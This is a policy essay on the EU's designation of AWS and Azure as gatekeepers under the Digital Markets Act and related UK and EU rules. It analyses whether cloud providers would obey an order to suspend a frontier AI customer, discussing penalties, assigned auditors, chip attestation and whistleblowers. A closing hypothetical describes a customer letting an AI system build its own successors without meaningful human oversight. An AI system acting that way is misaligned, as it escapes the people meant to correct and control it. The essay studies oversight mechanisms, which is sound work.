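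*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. The outage came four months after British supervision began. If it seriously affected services to financial firms, Microsoft had to report it, and the regulators' response would be the first useful evidence of how they treat a failure at one of these companies. Resilience rules are meant to make failures rarer and recovery faster, so one outage does not mean the regime has failed.

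### Why AWS and Azure became gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), making them the first cloud services covered by that law. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, but AWS and Azure had stayed outside the law because of how it counts users.

A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by meeting numerical thresholds. It needs €7.5 billion in annual turnover for three years or a market value of €75 billion, which Amazon and Microsoft easily exceed. The service also needs at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These user thresholds suit an app store or a social network, but cloud providers sell mostly to businesses, and it is hard to say how many individuals use AWS. Someone who books a hotel on a website hosted by AWS may never know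 AWS was involved.

The DMA has a second route for such cases. The Commission can investigate whether a company has a significant impact on the EU market, whether its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and whether its position is entrenched and likely to last. It can weigh evidence such as size, lock-in, the cost of switching and the company's presence in neighbouring markets.

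The European Commission opened its investigations of AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, worked with the Dutch competition authority, and told the companies its provisional view on 25 June 2026. It gives its final reasons in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail use them to reach consumers, and proprietary technology makes it difficult to switch providers.

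AI was part of the European Commission's case. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) states that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Growing demand for AI seemed to stay largely within their own systems. The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic that make a provider reluctant to restrict a developer therefore also helped bring the provider under stricter competition law.

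### What has to change by June 2027

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Kirkwood identifies two duties that apply fairly directly to the cloud. Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users who want to switch between the software and services they reach through its platform, which might stop a provider from tying its own applications to its cloud. Article 6(9) requires a gatekeeper to give users continuous, real-time access to data so that they can take it elsewhere.

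A Commission official described two more duties, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of reports by Reuters and Computer Weekly. The companies may not use information from services on their clouds to compete with the businesses that run those services. They also may not impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties or long data retention periods, on customers who want to end a contract.

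These duties may not address the main cause of lock-in. A retailer with continuous access to its data on AWS could copy its sales records to another cloud every day. But if it had written its software around AWS's own database and security tools, it would still have to rewrite that software before it could leave. The Commission itself identified proprietary technology as an obstacle to switching. According to Faisal, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that cloud providers might in future be required to make their services work together.

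A third Commission inquiry is examining whether the DMA suits cloud services. Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations* lists the inquiry's subjects as barriers to connecting rival services, limits on business users' access to data, bundling and unbalanced contract terms. The inquiry could lead to duties better suited to the cloud, but Amazon and Microsoft must comply with the existing ones in the meantime. A separate law, the EU Data Act, already requires all cloud providers, including Google, to support customers switching providers.

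A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. The limit rises to 20 percent for repeated violations, according to 张 and 张 (2026), in *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The 10 percent limit is about 20 times the maximum total of DORA's daily penalties for a company with the same turnover.

### Amazon's appeal and Microsoft's complaint

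Amazon said the designation was wrong on the facts and the law and that it would appeal. Andrew DeVore, one of its lawyers, warned that the decision could discourage investment, slow Europeans' access to AI and raise their costs, Faisal reports. AWS had made a related argument when the investigation opened, calling the cloud sector "extremely dynamic," according to Agence Europe.

An appeal does not in itself suspend the duties, and it may be hard to win. The EU's General Court has dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation for the App Store and iOS, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. Amazon may have a stronger case than Apple's, because AWS did not meet the numerical thresholds and the Commission had to rely on its own assessment of the market.

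Microsoft's main public complaint was that the Commission had not designated Google as a gatekeeper too. Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reports that the company criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft argued that designating only two of the three large rivals could distort competition. In *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also asks the Commission to investigate Google, but it wants tougher enforcement against all three companies.

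The complaint has some merit. Google's cloud is smaller than Azure, but Google also competes with its own cloud customers. Customers who leave Azure because switching has become easier could move to a company that does not have the same duties. Microsoft also stands to gain, since an investigation of Google would burden a competitor.

Euronews' *Microsoft calls for AI limits, EU tightens cloud rules* (2026) noted that Microsoft published its appeal for compulsory AI testing and customer checks on the same day. That appeal is compatible with Microsoft's objection to the gatekeeper duties. Customer checks under American law would bind Microsoft's rivals too, while the gatekeeper duties do not bind Google. A company worried about losing customers to a less regulated rival would support the checks and object to the duties.

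Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reached a similar conclusion more slowly, in a cloud inquiry that ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that competition was not working well, partly because of technical barriers and the fees customers pay to move data out. It also found that Microsoft's software licences put rival clouds at a disadvantage. Amazon and Microsoft rejected the conclusions.

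The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator write rules for each company and fine a company that breaks them up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The group did not order either company to change its terms, and designation requires a separate investigation. The inquiry therefore imposed no new duties and doesn't show whether the companies would comply with any.

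### Which duties the companies accepted

| Regime | What it requires of cloud providers | Penalties | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Provide information, admit inspectors, answer recommendations | Up to 1 percent of average daily turnover per day for six months, for obstruction; possible loss of bank customers after a refused recommendation | No prominent challenge |
| UK critical third parties | Test services, assess themselves, report incidents, follow directions | Public censure; limits or a ban on sales to financial firms; no fines | Google welcomed the framework, with conditions |
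| Digital Markets Act | Let customers move data and switch; do not use their data to compete with them | Up to 10 percent of annual worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations | Amazon will appeal; Microsoft objects to Google's omission |
| UK competition inquiry | Nothing directly | None unless the CMA later designates a company | Amazon and Microsoft rejected the findings |

The large providers have contested competition rules much more openly than resilience rules. Claims Journal quotes a Google Cloud spokesperson as saying that the British financial regime could increase "understanding, transparency, and trust" if it is implemented effectively and with "meaningful industry engagement". Amazon, by contrast, is going to court over the DMA, an EU competition law.

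Revenue is the obvious explanation. A provider loses sales and reputation when its service fails, so resilience testing partly pays for itself. Banks are also more willing to buy from a supplier their supervisors have examined. Duties to help customers switch providers make it easier for every customer to leave, which is consistent with the earlier ranking, in which they put more revenue at risk than inspection does.

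But the two kinds of law also differ in enforcement power. A provider has less reason to fight an overseer that can only make recommendations than a regulator that can fine it a tenth of its turnover. If DORA's overseers could order expensive changes and impose the same fines, providers might resist them just as hard. The resilience regimes may also look uncontroversial only because nobody has published a difficult demand yet.

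So far, cloud providers have complied with DORA and the British regime only formally. Neither regime is known to have made a provider give up a large customer.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

DORA's inspection powers would suit AI oversight well. If a law required Azure to check every customer that planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations, inspectors with a lead overseer's powers could ask for a list of the largest accounts, compare the customer files with billing records and question the employees who approved each sale. They could find out whether Microsoft had accepted inadequate answers from an important customer without examining that customer's model or data.

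The registers of contracts would help too. If AI developers had to list all their compute contracts, as banks list their technology suppliers, a regulator could see that one company was renting from five providers at once. The regulator could also compare the developer's list with the providers' records. This would reveal a contract that the developer left out, and might reveal sales that a provider under-reported, unless both sides omitted the same contract.

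DORA also dictates some contract terms before any dispute begins. A bank's contract with any technology supplier must require the supplier to cooperate fully with the bank's supervisors. For important services, it must also allow inspections and audits that no other contract term can obstruct. An AI law could require similar clauses in every large compute contract. Google and Amazon reportedly accepted tight limits on how they could act against Israel when they negotiated the Nimbus contract. To affect that contract, a compulsory clause would have had to be in force before the negotiation, and a government buying for its own military might well exempt itself or refuse to sign.

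Customer checks would let cloud providers look closely at customers that compete with them. The DMA's ban on using customers' data to compete with them could solve this problem. Developers would be less reluctant to answer questions if a rule kept oversight records away from the provider's product and investment teams. An inspector would have to verify that the teams were separate.

National borders would seriously weaken this kind of oversight if it were applied to AI. Under rules like DORA's, a European AI regulator could inspect a training cluster in Texas only if the provider consented and the American authorities did not object. In banking, the provider at least has important operations and customers in Europe. An AI developer could train a model entirely in the United States and offer it to Europeans only afterwards, when inspecting the cluster could no longer affect the training run.

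### When the regulator wants a customer refused

Financial supervisors want cloud providers to keep serving their customers. DORA requires the lead overseer to minimise disruption to customers outside finance, and gives a provider 30 days to explain how a proposed recommendation would affect those customers. An AI regulator, by contrast, might ask a provider to disrupt a customer's service deliberately. Microsoft can improve Azure's backup systems for a bank supervisor without losing customers, but an order to stop serving OpenAI would cost it about a tenth of its revenue.

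DORA's response to a refused recommendation would not work well here either. If a provider ignores the overseer, supervisors can tell banks to stop using it, and banks have to obey because they need authorisation to operate. In an AI case, the customer is the company whose activity worries the regulator. A regulator with authority over the developer could order it to stop directly. It would need the cloud provider mainly when the developer disobeyed or was outside its jurisdiction, and a recommendation to the provider is too weak for those cases.

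The British power of direction is a better model, since a regulator can use it to order a provider to stop doing something. An AI law would need its own version, because the existing power covers only the resilience of services supplied to financial firms. It would also need a penalty that a regulator could impose without cutting off thousands of unrelated customers.

Speed is another problem. The Commission opened its cloud investigations in November 2025, and the resulting duties take full effect in June 2027, almost 19 months later. A developer could finish the 145-day training run described earlier nearly four times in that period. A regulator could designate a provider in advance, so that it already had its powers when a worrying run began, but DORA's later steps are also slow. With 30 days for comments, 60 days for a reply and 30 days before a penalty, a provider could probably delay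 until the run was finished. An authority would need an emergency power of the kind described earlier to halt training.

The DMA should provide better evidence than the resilience rules have of whether cloud providers will give up revenue when a regulator requires it. If Amazon and Microsoft make switching easier by June 2027, they will have given up some of the income that lock-in protects. But they would lose it gradually as many customers chose to leave, and customers leaving rivals might replace some of them. An order to refuse a frontier developer would take away one very large account at once, against the wishes of both the provider and the developer.

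## What would make a provider's acceptance of oversight credible

A promise to obey a regulator costs a provider very little until the regulator asks it to give up an important customer. The promise is credible if keeping it would still be the provider's better choice at that moment. For a company that cares only about money, that means

p × (F + L) > R

Here p is the probability that somebody discovers and proves a breach, F is the penalty, and L is anything else the provider would lose as a result, such as other customers. R is the profit the provider keeps by serving the customer anyway, which is smaller than the customer's bill because the provider has costs and could rent some of the chips to somebody else.

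Suppose the customer brings in $3 billion of profit a year, a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered, and L is zero. Half of the penalty, F, must then exceed $3 billion, so F must exceed $6 billion. If only one breach in four were discovered, F would have to exceed $12 billion.

Executives may obey the law because they think they should, or because they fear prison. But a regulator cannot see their motives, so it is safer to write the rule for a provider that would disobey if doing so were profitable.

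### Three real penalties applied to one provider

Illinois can fine an AI developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its frontier AI law and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to public agencies. The EU's DORA and DMA instead set penalties as a share of turnover. The table shows the penalties under all three laws for a provider with $300 billion in annual turnover.

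| Penalty | Maximum for this provider | Expected cost if p is one half | Duties it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois fine for a first violation | $1 million | $500,000 | AI developers' duties on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| DORA: 1 percent of average daily turnover, every day for six months | About $1.5 billion | About $750 million | Giving overseers information and admitting inspectors |
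| DMA: 10 percent of annual turnover | $30 billion | $15 billion | Letting customers switch and move their data |

Only the DMA fine is large enough to deter this provider, and it would do so even if the chance of discovery were just above one in ten. The DORA penalty would not deter it even if discovery were certain. One percent of the provider's turnover is $3 billion a year, the same as its profit from the customer, so each day's profit would cover that day's penalty.

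None of these penalties applies to a provider that ignores an order to suspend a dangerous AI customer. A legislature would have to create the duty to suspend and attach a fine as large as the DMA's.

The amounts in the table are also maximums. A provider will compare R with what it expects to pay after years of appeals. If it expected to pay a tenth of the DMA maximum, F would be $3 billion, and a 50% chance of paying that would not outweigh $3 billion in profit.

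Fines based on turnover work less well on a smaller provider that depends on one customer. Brackett notes that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, got 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. For a provider in that position, a 50 percent chance of being fined 10 percent of turnover has an expected cost of 5 percent of turnover. That would outweigh the profit from keeping the customer only if the provider made less than about 8 cents of profit on each dollar the customer paid.

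### The same duty for every provider

R includes the profit a provider would lose if customers left for a less demanding rival. A duty that binds every provider removes much of that loss, but not the loss from an order to suspend a particular customer. The duty also fails if it doesn't cover all computing, for example because a developer owns its data centre or rents capacity abroad.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using the supply of chips to close such gaps. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training, and countries without a certified regulatory system could not import them. This adds to L. A provider that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres might lose more by missing one generation of chips than by paying a fine. But providers know that a government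 that wants those data centres built quickly will hesitate to withhold the chips.

### Contracts that allow inspection and suspension

An AI law could require certain terms in large compute contracts, as DORA does in banks' contracts. Inspection rights would raise p. A clause letting the provider suspend service on a written order without breaching the contract would lower R, because the customer could not claim damages.

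The contract could also settle who pays for idle machines. If minimum payments like Anthropic's stayed due during a lawful suspension, the provider would lose little by obeying, and the developer would have a strong reason to avoid a suspension. The provider would need to deduct whatever it earned by renting the machines to others, because otherwise it might profit from the suspension and welcome one against a competitor. This arrangement would fail if the developer ran out of money, which could easily happen while its main product is offline.

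Inspection clauses do little if the regulator never uses them. Governments may also exempt their own purchases from oversight, or demand terms that forbid the provider from suspending service, as Israel reportedly did in its Nimbus cloud contract.

### Auditors whom the provider cannot choose or dismiss

Of the three American states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework requirements. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Wilson Sonsini adds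 that the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials.

These safeguards are useful, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can presumably choose a different one next year. If an auditor earns $5 million a year from a client and hopes to keep the work for ten years, a damaging report could cost it almost $50 million in future fees, even though this year's fee is safe.

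The officials who enforce the Illinois law may not see the worst findings either. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins. The developer keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators who know what to ask for might obtain it later.

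A law for cloud providers could fix both problems. The regulator would assign an auditor from an approved list for a fixed term, say five years, and pay it from a levy on the industry. Only the regulator could end the appointment early. The auditor would send its full report to the regulator and the provider on the same day.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a related idea for testing models. The tests would be done by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. But if developers could choose among the authorised testers, the testers would still have a reason to please them.

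Assigned auditors raise p, but there may not be enough of them, since many of the experts work for the companies they would audit or hope to. Barring auditors from working for the provider for two years after an audit would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also make auditors harder to recruit.

### Keeping sales staff and model developers out of the decision

The person who approves a customer often has different incentives from the company. A sales manager who accepts a doubtful $200 million account may get a bonus this year, while any fine comes much later and is paid by shareholders. A separate compliance unit, whose staff earn nothing extra from sales, could make the decision instead. Its head would report to the board, and the provider would have to tell the regulator whenever it dismissed the head or overruled the unit's refusal of a customer. Inspectors could then check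 the overruled refusals first, which would raise p considerably for the accounts that matter most.

The compliance unit would also have to keep its files from the teams that build the provider's own models. Companies' assurances about such barriers deserve some suspicion, given what FTC staff found about supposedly separate negotiations over investments and cloud contracts. Separation also offers little protection against the chief executive, who can read the compliance files and also has to consider the share price.

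A more drastic option is to give an independent company the customer files and the power to disconnect machines, as some sovereign clouds in Europe already give local companies control of operations. If the operator owned no shares in AI developers and earned a fixed fee, its own R would be close to zero. If it earned a percentage of sales, it would be as reluctant to lose customers as the provider, perhaps more so if it was small and had one big customer. The operator would also need the provider's software and probably its engineers, who could delay a suspension without openly refusing one. If another country controlled the operator, the regulator might have no authority over it.

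### Records that outsiders can check

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, can raise p without anyone having to trust the provider's staff. This works only if outsiders can get the statements and verify them independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of verifying the compute figures that companies reported.

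Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed, anonymised usage reports. To test those reports, an auditor could pick chips at random and send each one a cryptographic challenge. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work.

Random checks can be effective even when they cover few of a provider's chips. Suppose a provider secretly continues a forbidden run on 20,000 of its one million chips. Each check has a 2 percent chance of reaching one of those chips, so the chance that 200 checks reach at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent.

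The calculation assumes that the auditor has a complete list of chips and can recognise every one doing forbidden work. A provider could leave a whole building off the list, so Belfield also wants inspectors to visit data centres, look for tampering and compare what they find with the usage reports. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that they were designed for debugging and that people can reach them through the chip's firmware. It recommends hardware that reveals tampering, a standard it compares to nuclear inspections, but does not insist that the hardware be tamper-proof.

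Better measurements would expose hidden computing, but inspectors would still have to read a provider's files to find out whether it had knowingly accepted a customer's false account of who owned that customer.

### Suspending a service without harming its other users

A suspension order is easier to obey if it is narrow and temporary, because R is then smaller. If the order also gives reasons and allows an appeal, a court is more likely to uphold it, so the provider will expect to pay more of the fine for ignoring it.

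The United States has already tried a much cruder form of outside oversight. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cyber capabilities. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models online.

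Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the researchers who found the technique worked at Amazon. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so an appeals process would need an independent expert to repeat any test that a provider had run on a competitor's product.

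The restrictions ended in stages. After two weeks, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). DW describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June, the department lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

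Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with use temporarily capped at half the usual weekly limits. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer than users of Anthropic's own platforms, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

Anthropic's response is good evidence that an AI company will promptly withdraw its best product when ordered to, even if it thinks the order is mistaken. It is weaker evidence about cloud providers, because the government sent the order to Anthropic and never asked the providers to act against a customer that wanted to keep offering its product.

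Only the staged return in this procedure is worth copying. A better order would name the model or training run, explain the danger, and expire on a fixed date unless a judge extended it. Lawyers with security clearance could examine any secret evidence. Harmless users would keep their data and their access to older models, and organisations that depended on the suspended model could apply for exemptions.

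Anthropic said in June that it supported giving government the power to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts". Amodei would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the others. He also wants protection against political favouritism.

However, exemptions can defeat the order. A developer that ran hospitals' software on the same system as a dangerous model could argue that no part of the system was safe to switch off. Regulators would have to decide in advance which services needed protection and make developers keep them separate from such models.

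### Employees who report and figures on refusals

Microsoft learned what Unit 8200 was keeping on its cloud because insiders talked to reporters, and an inspector might also need employees to point out which files to open. If inspectors alone would discover one breach in four, and employees would independently report one in three, the chance that both miss a breach is ¾ × ⅔, or one half, so p rises from a quarter to a half. In the example at the start of this section, that cuts the necessary penalty from $12 billion to $6 billion.

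Illinois requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that employees who use it must receive monthly updates, and that officers and directors get a quarterly summary. Employees can also call the attorney general's hotline. In California, employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

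These protections concern AI developers. A version for cloud providers would have to cover contractors and the sales, billing and compliance staff who handle other companies' accounts. Employees also need a direct route to the regulator, because an internal channel is a poor choice when the directors who read the summaries want to keep the customer. Even then, anonymity gives little protection if only a few people knew about the account. Employees with security clearances may commit a crime by reporting anything, unless the law names an official who may receive their reports.

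Published figures on refusals would put some pressure on providers through L, because customers, investors and journalists could see which companies never turned anyone away. A simple count would be easy to manipulate. A provider that refuses 400 customers worth $10,000 each gives up $4 million, one hundredth of what it would give up by refusing a single customer worth $400 million. Providers should therefore publish the revenue they gave up, the number of large customers they checked and the number of refusals that managers overruled.

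A low figure would still be hard to interpret, since a provider may have had no dangerous customers. The regulator could send providers applications from invented companies with obvious warning signs and publish how many each provider accepted. It would also have to delay or combine some figures, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the customer.

### An order to suspend the largest customer

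A hypothetical American regulator has all these tools and can fine a provider up to 10 percent of its turnover for ignoring a suspension order. The provider has $300 billion in turnover, earns $3 billion a year from its largest AI customer and owns $50 billion of that customer's shares. Inspectors find that the customer is letting an AI system build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Constantin, Smith wants to put this off limits to private companies, along with AI designed to break encryption. The regulator orders the provider to stop the customer's training run for 90 days.

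Ninety days of profit from the whole account is $740 million. If the provider could recover half of that by renting the chips to others, it would lose $370 million. If the suspension also reduced the customer's value by 10 percent, the provider's shares in the customer would lose $5 billion, so disobeying could be worth about $5.4 billion to the provider.

Suppose the provider expects to pay a third of the maximum fine, or $10 billion, after appeals. With an even chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $5 billion, slightly too little to deter it. Inspectors in the data centre and random checks on the chips might raise the chance to 90 percent and the expected penalty to $9 billion, which would make obeying the better choice. Under a daily penalty like DORA's, 90 days of disobedience would cost at most $740 million, so the provider would do better to keep the run going.

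On the first day, the mechanisms mostly work. The compliance unit receives the order, the contract permits the suspension, and other providers have instructions not to take over the training run. Engineers save a copy of the unfinished model and stop training it, while older models keep answering users.

Microsoft recommends a similar device for high-risk systems, an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. It wants the brake tested in advance. That would be essential here, because a company that rents out raw machines may not know which of them are training the new model and which are serving a hospital. If the customer has mixed the two, the provider must either let the run continue or cut off the hospital.

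A suspension order fails if the customer has already copied the unfinished model to its own data centre or to a cloud company abroad, and has enough chips there to continue training. The provider could block further copying, but in Europe that might conflict with its duty as a gatekeeper to give customers continuous access to their data. A European suspension law would need an explicit exception to that duty.

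Enforcement would also be harder if the provider were training the model itself. By complying, the provider would lose the launch of its own product. No contract would apply, and the engineers carrying out the order would work for the company subject to it. The regulator would have to rely almost entirely on inspectors, chip checks and employees willing to report a breach.

A suspension lasting weeks would strain the customer's finances. If a developer owed its provider billions, as OpenAI owes Microsoft, and lost its next model, it might default, and its suppliers, investors and government customers would all have reason to want the suspension lifted.

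A provider with good political connections may not need to disobey an order, because it can ask the government to withdraw it. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and worries about foreign competition, though The Next Web notes that this was analysis, not an official explanation. A law could require the regulator to publish its reasons for lifting an order and a record of its meetings with the companies. Companies would still apply pressure, but an official who gave in would have to explain publicly why the training run was now safe.
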